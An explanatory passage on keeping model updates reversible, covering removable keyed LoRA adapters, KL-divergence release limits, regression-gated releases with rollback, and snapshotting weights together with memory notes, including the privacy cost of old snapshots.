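Removable adapters can store each new thing a model learns separately. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) train a new adapter for each edit and then freeze it. Each adapter has one or more keys representing the inputs it was trained on, and the system uses the adapter only when a new input closely matches a key. Deleting the key switches the edit off. In one example, an edited model correctly placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Cancer. After the researchers deleted the key, the model returned to its original wrong answer, Hydra.

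They demonstrated this on only five questions. Keeping lessons in separate adapters makes it harder to combine them or apply them to new cases, and each new adapter takes up more storage. Removing a faulty adapter doesn't fully undo its effects if a later adapter learned from answers that the faulty one had influenced.

Limiting how far a model can move from a tested checkpoint reduces how much a rollback has to reverse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends blocking a release if a better test score coincides with an unusually high KL divergence from a reference model. It bases the limit on earlier stable training runs. Such a limit also restricts how much the model can learn, and a low average divergence can still hide a rare but dangerous change.

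Releasing updates only after they pass checks prevents some faults from reaching users. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system in which a new version must improve on unseen tasks and lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy on the tests for each earlier release. The system also records which version each release was trained from, and a rollback restores that earlier version. Returning from version 20 to version 4 would therefore take 16 rollbacks.

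Such checks also delay or block good updates. In the robot study, they rejected 22.5% of the good ones. The detector meant to trigger a rollback missed 3 of 12 faults that the researchers had deliberately deployed, so good monitoring was still needed after release, even with checks beforehand.

A system that moves lessons from notes into weights needs snapshots that save both at the same moment. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an adapter on stored records of experience, then compares the updated model without those records to the original model with them. It removes a skill's records from the searchable memory only if the updated model scores about as well and reaches a minimum score. Suppose such a system removes the note about the supplier that lists tax twice, because version 6 no longer needs it. If the developer later restores version 4's weights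 but keeps the current notes, neither the weights nor the notes will contain the lesson.

Restoring version 4's notes along with its weights solves this, but it discards every correct note written since. The snapshots also take up space and keep old copies of personal data. If a company agrees to delete a customer's records, it has to delete them from its snapshots too, or a later rollback could bring them back.
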